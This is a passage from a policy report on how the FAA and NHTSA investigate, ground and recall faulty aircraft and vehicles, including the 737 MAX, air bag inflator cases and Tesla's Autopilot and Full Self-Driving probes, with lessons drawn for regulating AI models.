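| 12 | 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines; most crews had never heard of it |
| 29 | 27 November | Boeing tells American Airlines pilots that a software fix might take about six weeks |
| 35 | 3 December | FAA analysts estimate more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's life without a fix |
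| 49 | 17 December | Boeing tells the FAA that its review of MCAS found no breach of the rules |
| 102 | 8 February 2019 | A draft FAA review also finds no breach by Boeing |
| 132 | 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people aboard |
| 133 | 11 March | The FAA tells other countries that it has no data on which to act |
| 134 | 12 March | The FAA again declines to ground the aircraft, as many other countries do so |
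| 135 | 13 March | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX |

The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) warned of repeated nose-down commands and a "possible impact with terrain" but did not name MCAS, although a draft had. The FAA later said it removed the name because pilots could not find it in their manuals and might be confused in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive listed symptoms too general to identify the fault and required no training.

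### Which step failed

The FAA could have grounded the aircraft in November 2018. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA's grounding order, relies on a general authority to meet emergencies that the agency already had in November. The order cites only "some similarities" between the crashes and the "possibility of a shared cause", yet an airline that defied it could lose its certificate. The FAA also knew enough in November to consider a grounding. In written answers to Congress, it said that it had decided by 7 November that the permanent solution was to redesign MCAS.

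In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expected pilots to react to this kind of failure in four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. The 24-hour reporting rule was little help because it covers failures and defects in finished products, and the test took place more than four years before the FAA certified the aircraft. A similar rule for AI could miss providers' internal test results.

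The missing result mattered because the December risk estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The committee translated the estimate of 15 crashes over 30 years as one every two years, but that overstates the danger in 2019, when the fleet was less than a tenth of the planned 4,800 aircraft that the estimate assumed. If each of the 4,800 flew for 30 years, there would be 15 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years, or one per 9,600. Boeing was expected to have a fix by July 2019. A fleet averaging 400 aircraft would fly about 230 aircraft-years in the seven months before then, so at that rate the chance of another crash was about 2.4%.

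A regulator could defend accepting that risk for seven months. But if one pilot in ten had failed to respond, the risk would have been more than 20%. The decision to keep flying therefore depended heavily on how often pilots would fail to respond, which nobody had measured properly. The FAA ran simulator sessions to verify the procedure, according to the notice it sent abroad after the second crash (FAA, 2019), but showing that a procedure works does not show how often a startled crew will carry it out in time.

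The FAA also treated a warning and a full grounding as its only options. It could have ordered simulator training, or stopped approving new aircraft until the fix was ready. Instead, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the crashes. Meanwhile, Boeing and the FAA both checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They found that nobody had, but this was little evidence of whether the aircraft was safe.

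The last three days are harder to judge. On 12 March an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk to the fleet at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, according to a Reuters report on the transportation department's inspector general, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. In covering the inspector general's 2023 findings, FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* describes officials rejecting their engineers' advice, while AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* describes them waiting for better data. In both accounts, the engineers saw a danger and their superiors wanted more evidence before acting.

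That evidence arrived on 13 March, when Boeing showed the FAA that the two flight paths matched and that the Ethiopian aircraft's wing flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to operate. Politics may also have mattered, since President Trump called for the emergency order before the FAA issued it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Other countries had grounded the aircraft on much the same public facts because they put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep flying. Two crashes of a new model in five months seem to justify that approach, at least for the few days it takes to compare flight data.

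### Return to service and the 2020 law

The fix was expected to take six weeks but took 616 days from the grounding. New faults caused part of the delay. In January 2020 the updated software stopped a test aircraft's flight computers from starting, though it had worked in simulators. In August the FAA published the proposed remedy for comment, using the slower type of directive because the grounding had removed the immediate danger.

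The final version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), required new flight software, revised manuals, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a test flight. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates once instead of repeatedly. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, but it still had to approve each American airline's pilot training. FAA staff, rather than Boeing's, would certify every MAX built since the grounding.

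Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the next month. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including any system that acts without a pilot's command, and update it when they learn something new. This partly closes the reporting gap illustrated by the 2012 simulator test. The Act also tightened control over the company employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, barred managers from pressuring them, and required the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots react. It did not set a deadline for deciding whether to ground an aircraft.

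### The door plug, January 2024

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at about 16,000 feet. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries, according to CBS News. The FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day.

The FAA did not need to know the cause to act, because a hole in the cabin is unsafe whatever made it. It could also tell quickly which aircraft were affected. FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) gives the number with the plug as about 171, and airlines could inspect each one in four to eight hours. Under FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), an aircraft could fly again once it had passed an approved inspection and its operator had made any needed repairs. In 2019, inspections could not have cleared any 737 MAX, because they all ran the same software.

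However, the inspection method was not ready when the FAA issued the order. The FAA approved a method on 8 January, but Boeing was rewriting the instructions a day later after receiving feedback. Airlines then inspected 40 aircraft so that the agency could study the results. The FAA approved the final process on 24 January, 18 days after the grounding, and refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX. By 5 February about 95% of the American aircraft had passed, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA could ground the aircraft before the inspection method was ready because it had already told airlines that an inspection would end the order.

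The FAA also had to judge which aircraft the order should cover. The older 737-900ER has an identical plug, and some airlines had found problems with its bolts. The FAA recommended checks on that model but did not require them, according to ch-aviation, an industry news service. The 737-900ER had flown for years without losing a plug, so a manufacturing fault was a better explanation than the shared design.

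The NTSB did not determine the cause of the door plug blowout until June 2025. Four bolts were missing because Boeing's workers had opened the plug in the factory and closed it without reinstalling them. NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* reports that nobody documented the work, so no inspector checked it. If the FAA had waited for that explanation, the aircraft would have flown uninspected for 17 months.

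A fault in an AI model is more like the Boeing 737 MAX's design fault in 2019 than the door plug failure in 2024, because every copy of the model has the same weights. A regulator restricting a faulty model could still name in its order the test that a corrected version must pass for the restriction to be lifted, and could publish that test later if necessary.

### Protecting people who report

The FAA's steps depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control instruction. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain a few weeks earlier and reported it to their company, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

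The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes directly to the agency that regulates them. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot sends a report within 10 days, has had no violation in the past five years, and did not act deliberately. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has collected more than two million reports.

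Many airlines also run programs in which a committee from the company, the union and the FAA reviews employees' reports and agrees on corrections instead of punishment. Under a separate program, if a company promptly discloses its own violation and fixes the problem, the FAA normally sends a letter instead of seeking a fine.

The case for protection is that the regulator learns about errors it would otherwise never hear of, and gives up only penalties it could rarely have imposed. Excluding deliberate acts answers much of the worry that protection shelters reckless people. The objection to protecting companies is stronger. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for 1,451 more flights with an FAA supervisor's consent. FAA inspectors who objected took the case to Congress, and the agency proposed a fine of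 $10.2 million. The disclosure program had let the airline report the problem instead of grounding the aircraft as required. Voluntary reports also can't be used to measure how common a fault is, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

Whistleblowers need a different kind of protection, because they usually accuse their employer and cannot rely on the regulator to keep them anonymous. A 2000 law protected airline workers from retaliation, and the 2020 Act extended that protection to manufacturers' employees. In its own investigation after the MAX crashes, the Senate Commerce Committee drew on seven whistleblowers from the FAA and industry, all of whom agreed to be named.

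Anonymous reporting would be harder to copy in AI. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands who fly similar routes, but only a handful of people may know about a particular fault in an unreleased model, and their employer could guess from the details who had reported it.

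## Vehicle defect investigators since 1966

Car owners risk little by reporting a fault in their own vehicle, and many do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, received 76,304 complaints in the year to March 2026, according to its *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*. It opened 38 investigations that year, while manufacturers began 1,008 recalls covering 39.6 million vehicles and items of equipment. NHTSA ordered none of these recalls. It can order a recall of any vehicle or part with a safety defect, which FDA cannot do for most drugs. Before April 2026, however, it had not used that power for decades.

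### How the powers grew

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, less than a year after the lawyer Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The Act let the government set safety standards for new vehicles and required manufacturers to warn owners about safety defects, but not to pay for repairs. Since 1974, manufacturers have had to repair the defect at no charge, replace the vehicle or refund its price.

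The next big change followed tire failures in the late 1990s, when the tread peeled off Firestone tires, mostly on Ford Explorers, and many of the cars rolled over. In 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 such failures, but the agency did not open an investigation until May 2000. Ford had begun replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia in 1999, and no law required it to tell NHTSA. Firestone announced a recall in August 2000, and NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths.

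That October Congress passed the TREAD Act, which created "early warning" reporting. Larger manufacturers now send NHTSA quarterly figures on warranty claims, complaints and property damage, along with details of claims that a defect killed or injured someone. They must also report a foreign recall of a similar vehicle within five working days. In 2019 NHTSA received more than 125,000 field reports and service bulletins, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020).

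Despite all this data, a fault in General Motors ignition switches did not come to light in time. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. Work Truck's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015) reports that NHTSA first looked at air bags that had failed to deploy in GM cars in 2007. GM did not begin its recall until February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM paid NHTSA $35 million, then the maximum penalty, for reporting the defect late. In December 2015 Congress tripled the maximum for a related series of violations to $105 million.

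A criminal case can cost a company far more. In March 2014 Toyota agreed to forfeit $1.2 billion for hiding defects that made its cars accelerate unexpectedly, according to *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*, by the department's Inspector General (Scovel, 2014). Investigators from several agencies had reviewed about 400,000 documents and interviewed more than 100 people.

The Obama administration had also asked Congress to let NHTSA act at once against an imminent hazard, as the FAA can. Congress left that out of the 2015 law, so NHTSA has no interim measure and can stop sales only by completing a defect decision or persuading the manufacturer.

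### From complaint to court

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, which has about 90 staff, does most of the work.

| Step | What NHTSA can do | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint screening | Read complaints and company data, and ask for more | Director of the defects office | An investigation, a recall or no action |
| Defect petition | Review a request that anyone may file | Defects office | A grant, which opens an investigation, or a published denial |
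| Preliminary evaluation | Demand documents and answers | Defects office | Closure, a recall or an upgrade |
| Engineering analysis | Demand more, question competitors, test and inspect | Defects office, then an expert panel | Closure, a recall or a recall request |
| Recall request letter | Ask for a recall and give reasons | Director of the defects office | A recall or a refusal |
| Initial decision | Formally find a defect and show the manufacturer the evidence | Associate administrator for enforcement | The end of the comment period |
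| Public meeting (optional) | Hear the manufacturer and anyone else interested | NHTSA | The close of the record |
| Final decision and order | Order owner notices and a free remedy | NHTSA administrator | A recall or a refusal |
| Court | Sue, through the Justice Department, to enforce a recall | Federal judge | Judgment or settlement |

During screening, engineers compare a vehicle model's complaint rate with those of similar models and score the risk on a grid. One axis combines how badly the fault could hurt someone with whether a driver would notice it coming, and the other is frequency, in five levels. A fault that could kill without warning scores red, the highest rating, from the second frequency level, while an equally deadly fault that drivers would notice scores red only from the fourth. A similar grid would suit chatbots, because a patient usually cannot tell when medical advice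 from one is wrong.

Neither a red score nor any number of complaints automatically triggers an investigation. NHTSA opened a case in November 2026 on five reports that a clip on a child seat had broken into small pieces. On the same day it opened another on 701 complaints about Honda engines that would not restart.

Outsiders can force a decision by petitioning NHTSA, which must grant or deny the petition within 120 days of receiving it and publish its reasons for a denial. Courts will not review a denial. NHTSA does not always meet the deadline. It received a petition about Ford engines on 13 June 2026 and formally opened its review on 23 October, 132 days later.

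A preliminary evaluation centres on the information request, a letter demanding technical details, complaints, warranty claims and records of design changes. NHTSA's *Defects*, a set of slides with data up to 2000, gives the manufacturer's deadline for replying as six weeks at this stage and seven during the second stage, the engineering analysis. In the second stage NHTSA can also write to competitors to learn whether their products fail as often. It can test parts at its centre in Ohio, survey owners and inspect vehicles. A chatbot regulator could also write to competitors, since a failure rate means little without the rates of other models for comparison.

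If the investigators find a defect and the manufacturer will not act, a panel of NHTSA experts reviews the case before the agency sends a letter requesting a recall. The letter is not an order, so a manufacturer that refuses breaks no rule unless the product is actually defective. NHTSA can skip the letter and the public meeting, as it explained in its *Initial Decision* (2026) on a Chinese air bag part. The law requires only that the manufacturer and anyone else interested have a chance to argue against the finding before it becomes final.

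A federal appeals court ruled in 1975, in a case about GM truck wheels, that the government can prove a defect without identifying an engineering or manufacturing fault, so NHTSA does not need to know why a product fails. This is a useful precedent for AI, because an investigator may be able to show that a model fails often, long before anyone can explain the failures from its weights.

A final decision makes it illegal to sell the defective equipment and obliges NHTSA to order a recall. If the manufacturer still refuses, the Justice Department can sue but must persuade a judge that the defect exists. In 1983 it sued GM to force a recall of about 1.1 million 1980 cars, arguing that their rear brakes locked too easily. The government lost in 1987, after the cars had been on the road for seven years.

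### Why most recalls count as voluntary

By law, a manufacturer must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it, then notify owners and offer a free remedy. Most recalls are therefore voluntary only in the sense that NHTSA did not order them.

An influenced recall is one that the manufacturer makes at NHTSA's urging during or after an investigation. According to *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, a 2026 note by the law firm Sidley, 12% of the 997 recalls in 2025 were influenced. NHTSA was probably involved in some of the other 88% too, although the firm describes them as having no NHTSA involvement. The agency meets many manufacturers regularly and credits those talks with prompting recalls that needed no formal investigation.

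The percentage also gives a recall of 50 buses the same weight as one of five million cars. According to NHTSA's slides, influenced recalls made up 23% of vehicle recalls from 1991 to 2000 but covered 64% of the recalled vehicles. At least in that decade, manufacturers seem to have needed prompting for the largest and most expensive recalls.

Manufacturers have good reasons to agree to a recall before they are ordered to. A letter setting out the evidence makes it hard to argue later that the company did not know about the defect, so refusing can add a penalty for late reporting to the cost of the recall. Investigations are also public, which worries buyers and helps people who are suing. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid fairly well, though a top step that has not been used for decades may not deter a company with good lawyers.

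The informal approach can leave a suspected defect unaddressed. Federal auditors found a case in which NHTSA declined to open an investigation because, after talks with the manufacturer, it believed the company was about to act. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not recall discussing the issue.

### Targets and the 2023 audit

That example comes from *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. The auditors drew a random sample of 27 from the 69 cases that the defects office opened in 2018 and 2019. They also chose eight of the 31 cases from 2021, all started early in the year. They read the files, interviewed the investigators and compared the time each case had taken with the agency's targets.

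Twenty-six of the 27 older cases (96%) had missed their target, as had seven of the eight newer ones. The second figure is weaker evidence about the agency as a whole, because the auditors did not choose the newer cases at random.

| Type of case | Target before 2023 | Target now | Average days, 2018–19 sample | Average days, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | 120 days | 4 months | 339 | 175 |
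| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 8 months | 617 | 296 |
| Recall query | 120 days | 8 months | 488 | None in sample |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 18 months | 1,001 | 307 |

A recall query examines whether an earlier recall worked. NHTSA opened one in November 2026 into a software update to Waymo's driverless cars. Eleven of the older cases and four of the newer ones were still open when the auditors counted, so the final averages must be higher.

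NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists the current targets. The earlier targets, about four and 12 months, go back at least to the slides with data from 2000, and Scovel gave the Senate the same figures in 2014. NHTSA probably changed them in spring 2023. The auditors, who finished their work that March, noted that NHTSA had not revisited its targets since 2011, and on 4 May the agency replied that it had revised them, without giving the new figures.

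Most of these cases would have missed even the longer targets. In both samples, the average preliminary evaluation took more than eight months (about 243 days). The average engineering analysis from 2018–19 took nearly twice as long as the new 18-month limit.

Staff blamed a surge in correspondence, slow approvals by managers, manufacturers' requests for extensions and the time leaders needed to word petition denials tactfully. The office and its supporting divisions grew from 54 staff in 2016 to 88 in 2021 but opened about as many cases each year, so a shortage of people can't be the whole explanation. The auditors also found records missing from 22 of 24 files they could check, and several databases that could not share information. In one case, managers had approved a manufacturer's extension, but the memo granting it came four months after the due date.

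NHTSA replied that exceeding an internal timeline did not show that its safety work was inadequate. It seeks fixes before a case closes, and it sometimes keeps a case open to check that a recall is working. That is a fair objection to the audit, which measured the time until closure and did not report average times until the remedy, which matter more to owners. But it does not explain the missing records or the late decisions on petitions, which NHTSA only has to grant or deny.

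The audit made 12 recommendations, including realistic targets with a plan to meet them, written records of talks with manufacturers, a single database and clear rules on when to open an investigation. NHTSA accepted ten in full and one in part. It rejected a standard procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, saying it needed flexibility, but agreed to record the results. In May 2023 it said it had already carried out about half of the recommendations and promised most of the rest by the end of July. The quarterly figures it now publishes count complaints, recalls and new investigations but give no durations, so they do not show whether it meets the longer targets.

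All the targets start on the day a case opens, but much of the delay comes earlier. In September 2021 the defects office had 182 possible defects under review, and 41% of them lacked the score meant to set their priority. The auditors followed ten of the highest-scoring issues. More than eight months later, five were still under review, three of them rated red. These issues were 771 days old on average. A deadline for AI investigations would have the same weakness if it started only when the regulator chose to open a case.

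### ARC, 2015 to 2026

ARC Automotive of Knoxville, Tennessee, makes inflators, the metal canisters that fill air bags with gas. Its dispute with NHTSA has gone through every step of the ladder except the final order and the court. NHTSA opened its investigation in July 2015, after inflators burst in a Chrysler minivan and a Kia, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2024).

In a crash, burning propellant heats gas stored in the inflator, and the gas escapes into the bag through a single hole. ARC joined the metal parts by spinning one against the other until they melted together, which leaves waste metal along the seam. NHTSA believes loose pieces of this waste can block the hole, so that pressure builds until the inflator bursts and throws metal at the driver or passenger. Investigators found the blockage still in place in some burst inflators and small dents around the hole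 in others. NHTSA also blames some ruptures on weak welds.

| Day | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 July 2015 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 388 | 4 August 2016 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis after a death in Canada |
| 449 | 4 October 2016 | NHTSA accuses ARC of withholding information |
| 2,845 | 27 April 2023 | NHTSA asks ARC for a recall |
| 2,859 | 11 May 2023 | ARC replies, disputing the defect |
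| 2,976 | 5 September 2023 | Initial decision that the inflators are defective |
| 3,006 | 5 October 2023 | Public meeting |
| 3,306 | 31 July 2024 | Second initial decision, with more detailed reasons |
| 3,446 | 18 December 2024 | NHTSA decides that it needs to investigate further |

NHTSA widened its information requests as the case went on. In August 2016 NHTSA (2016) asked about every doughnut-shaped front inflator that ARC had supplied for air bags. Eight weeks later NHTSA (2016) wrote to the chief executive that the company was neither supplying what the law required nor cooperating. NHTSA explained that it later extended the case to passenger-side inflators after some had burst in tests.

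In the meantime, GM and Volkswagen made five recalls between December 2018 and July 2022, covering fewer than 6,000 vehicles and spare parts in all, according to an NHTSA list. In May 2023, after the recall request, GM recalled nearly a million more. These recalls support NHTSA's claim that an open case can still produce remedies, but they left tens of millions of the inflators in use.

Two weeks after NHTSA's request, ARC Automotive replied that safety was a cornerstone of its business. It maintained that no defect existed, that NHTSA was relying on a hypothesis rather than technical conclusions, and that the agency lacked the authority it claimed (Fortune, 2023). Carmakers also objected in December 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2024).

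Their position has some force because the failures are so rare. By 2024 NHTSA knew of one death and at least seven injuries in the United States, from about 51 million inflators in 49 million vehicles. Most inflators never fire, but if one in 20 had, the eight casualties would amount to about one in every 320,000 deployments. NHTSA answers that more inflators will rupture, that nobody can tell which ones, and that a device meant to save a driver should not kill one. Both sides can accept the same numbers and still disagree about whether the risk is unreasonable, and the law sets no threshold.

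Responsibility is also hard to assign. ARC licensed its design to Delphi, which made about 11 million of the inflators, and the Delphi company that made them no longer exists. Thirteen carmakers installed the inflators. NHTSA maintains that the carmakers would have to recall the vehicles regardless of who is responsible for the parts. The same question of responsibility would arise if one provider supplied a faulty AI model that many other companies built into their products.

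In December 2024, after considering the comments, NHTSA announced that it would send more information requests to ARC, the carmakers and the air bag suppliers (Fortune, 2024). Sidley's note still described the matter as pending in 2026. By then the case was more than ten years old. The engineering analysis had taken 2,457 days to produce a recall request, against a target of 365.

### The first order in decades

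In April 2026 NHTSA took the same steps within weeks, this time over replacement inflators marked DTN60DB. They appear to come from a Chinese company, Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology (DTN). Unknown importers had probably brought them in illegally, and repair shops or others had fitted most of them to used cars after earlier crashes. NHTSA knew of 12 that had burst, killing ten drivers and severely injuring two.

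NHTSA skipped the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis on 21 October 2025. DTN answered the first information request in six weeks and ignored the second. NHTSA skipped the recall request and the public meeting, issued its initial decision on 2 April, and cut the comment period to 15 days. DTN argued that the inflators might be counterfeits and that other parts could have caused the deaths. In its *Final Decision*, issued on 29 April, NHTSA replied that autopsies and police reports link the injuries to the inflators, and that the product is defective regardless of who made it.

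The order came 190 days after the case opened and 27 days after the initial decision. The evidence was much stronger than in the ARC case, since every one of these inflators known to have been in a crash had burst, although NHTSA was unlikely to hear about any that had worked. No carmaker had installed the parts, so there was also less opposition, and Sidley suggests that NHTSA expected little legal resistance from DTN.

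Even so, NHTSA had received the first complaint on 16 June 2023, 858 days before it opened the investigation. Six of the ten drivers died before it opened. NHTSA published a warning about substandard replacement inflators in 2024, but it says it could not at first tell who had made the ones that burst. The final decision did not depend on the maker's name, which suggests that the agency could have acted on the markings sooner, once it had matched them across crashes.

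The order bans further sales but cannot easily reach the inflators already in cars. NHTSA has no list of the vehicles and has conceded that a traditional recall is unlikely. News 12's *Deadly replacement air bags may not show up in VIN recall searches* (2026) reports that owners who look up their car's identification number may find no warning. On 27 August 2026, 120 days after the order, one of the inflators killed a driver in Dallas, according to Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026). It was the eleventh known death and the first in a Chevrolet Equinox.

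## Automated driving under vehicle defect law, 2016 to 2026

Tesla can reach almost any car it has sold, unlike whoever imported the DTN inflators. It sends new software remotely, often overnight, and has done so repeatedly while NHTSA was investigating how those cars drive. Owners can therefore get a remedy within days, but by the time investigators reach a conclusion, few cars may still run the software involved in the crashes.

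### Autopilot, 2016 to 2023

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, mainly on highways. Engineers call it Level 2 automation, meaning the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, drove under a truck that was crossing the road.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
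| 28 June 2016 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation | – |
| 19 January 2017 | NHTSA closes it without finding a defect | 205 |
| 13 August 2021 | NHTSA opens a new evaluation, after crashes into parked emergency vehicles | 1,667 |
| 8 June 2022 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis | 299 |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla recalls about two million cars | 552 |
| 25 April 2024 | NHTSA closes the analysis and opens a query into the recall | 135 |

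In the first case, NHTSA concentrated on whether Autopilot and the emergency brakes had worked as designed. They had, because Tesla had not designed either to handle crossing traffic reliably. NHTSA also noted that Brown should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. It considered whether drivers would misuse the system, but during the inquiry Tesla had released an update that locked out drivers who kept ignoring warnings.

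NHTSA reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autopilot's steering function. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued for the data and in 2019 reported that mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. Those cars may not have been typical, so the increase doesn't show that Autopilot caused crashes, but the analysis left little support for the 40% figure.

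The NTSB, which investigated the same crash, recommended in 2017 that carmakers prevent such systems from working on roads they were not designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Florida, killing its driver. NHTSA did not open another defect investigation of Autopilot until August 2021, when it had counted 11 crashes at emergency scenes that injured 17 people and killed one.

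This time the agency asked whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive, and it wrote to 12 other carmakers for comparison. It found that in the emergency-scene crashes the driver could have seen the hazard for an average of eight seconds, while Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. In July 2023 it sent Tesla a Special Order, a demand for sworn answers. According to Teslarati, the order concerned a new setting that let drivers go for long periods without a prompt to put their hands on the wheel.

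Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall to settle the matter. The recall update made warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot's steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Cars began receiving it almost at once, 851 days (about 28 months) after the case opened. The delay was not unusual, since an investigation that used all the time in NHTSA's current targets would take 26 months. When NHTSA closed the analysis, it linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes.

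### Checking whether the recall worked

NHTSA normally judges a recall partly by how many owners bring their cars in for repair. That number is of little use when the manufacturer can install the remedy remotely in nearly every car. The recall's success then depends on whether the new software reduces crashes, which is much harder to establish.

NHTSA opened its query because cars with the December 2023 update were still crashing, and it soon counted 20 such crashes. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same problems. Twenty crashes in a few months could be better or worse than before, depending on how far people drove with Autopilot on. Even if they knew the mileage, investigators would struggle to separate the effect of the recall from that of the other updates. The query was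 still open more than a year later.

### The crash-reporting order

Drivers may not know whether software was steering when they crashed, and a driverless taxi has no driver to file a complaint. In June 2021 NHTSA therefore issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required more than 100 companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems or fully automated ones. Companies had to report a crash if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it switched itself off at the last moment.

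A company had to report a crash within one day of learning about it, and send an update on the tenth day, if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. Operators of fully automated cars reported their minor crashes monthly. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also ended reporting of Level 2 crashes in which towing was the only trigger, and of minor crashes of automated cars that caused little damage.

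Carmakers reported 392 Level 2 crashes in roughly the first ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. These counts don't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because Tesla had many more such cars in use and collected crash data from them automatically, while other carmakers often relied on owners to tell them about crashes. A crash report also doesn't show that the software was at fault. In July 2026, for instance, NTSB investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden Tesla's system in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash*).

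The reports are useful only if companies send them on time. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after finding many reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. One person died on 28 November 2023, and Tesla filed its report 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. Giving companies four more days to report adds little to delays of that length, and it may produce fuller first reports.

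### Full Self-Driving: two open investigations

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) extends automation to city streets. Despite its name, it is also a Level 2 system, and Tesla holds the driver responsible at all times.

FSD relies on cameras, and its software is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust obscures their view and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an evaluation of this function on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis 517 days later, on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD either gave no warning or gave one immediately before impact.

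Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives Tesla's estimate that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. Tesla meanwhile kept adding features, and during the evaluation NHTSA wrote to the company about one that might encourage drowsy drivers to turn FSD on.

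NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, shows what defect investigators now ask about learned software. Its 24 questions cover:

- the FSD version running in each crash, and monthly mileage with FSD on;
- how often the visibility warning fired wrongly or failed to fire, and ten random training examples of each condition that triggers it;
- why Tesla changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
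- every relevant update, including any planned for the next 120 days, and whether Tesla will file a recall for it.

NHTSA could use the mileage to calculate crash rates. Its request for training examples went well beyond the drawings and warranty claims of an ordinary case, but the agency asked for samples and test results, not the model itself.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's information request. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on crashes, updates and testing. NHTSA can impose a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a cap of about $139 million. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach the cap. The engineering analysis still appears to be open, and its 18-month target for completion runs to September 2027.

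The other investigation concerns traffic violations. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), it opened on 7 October 2025, covers 2,882,566 vehicles, and began with 58 reports of cars running red lights, entering opposing lanes and making similar errors. There were 14 crashes, in which 23 people were injured. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning to step in. A system that depends on a driver's supervision is unsafe if it acts faster than the driver can respond.

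Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem there. The fix helped local drivers, but unless investigators could still get the old software, they lost a place where they might have reproduced the fault.

In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars, at NHTSA's request, partly because FSD could drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane. NHTSA's 2025 case involves some of the same behaviour, with 11 reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes meant for going straight. Between the recall and the 2025 case, Tesla replaced much of FSD's hand-written driving code with a neural network. The original remedy may have failed, or the new software may have learned the same fault.

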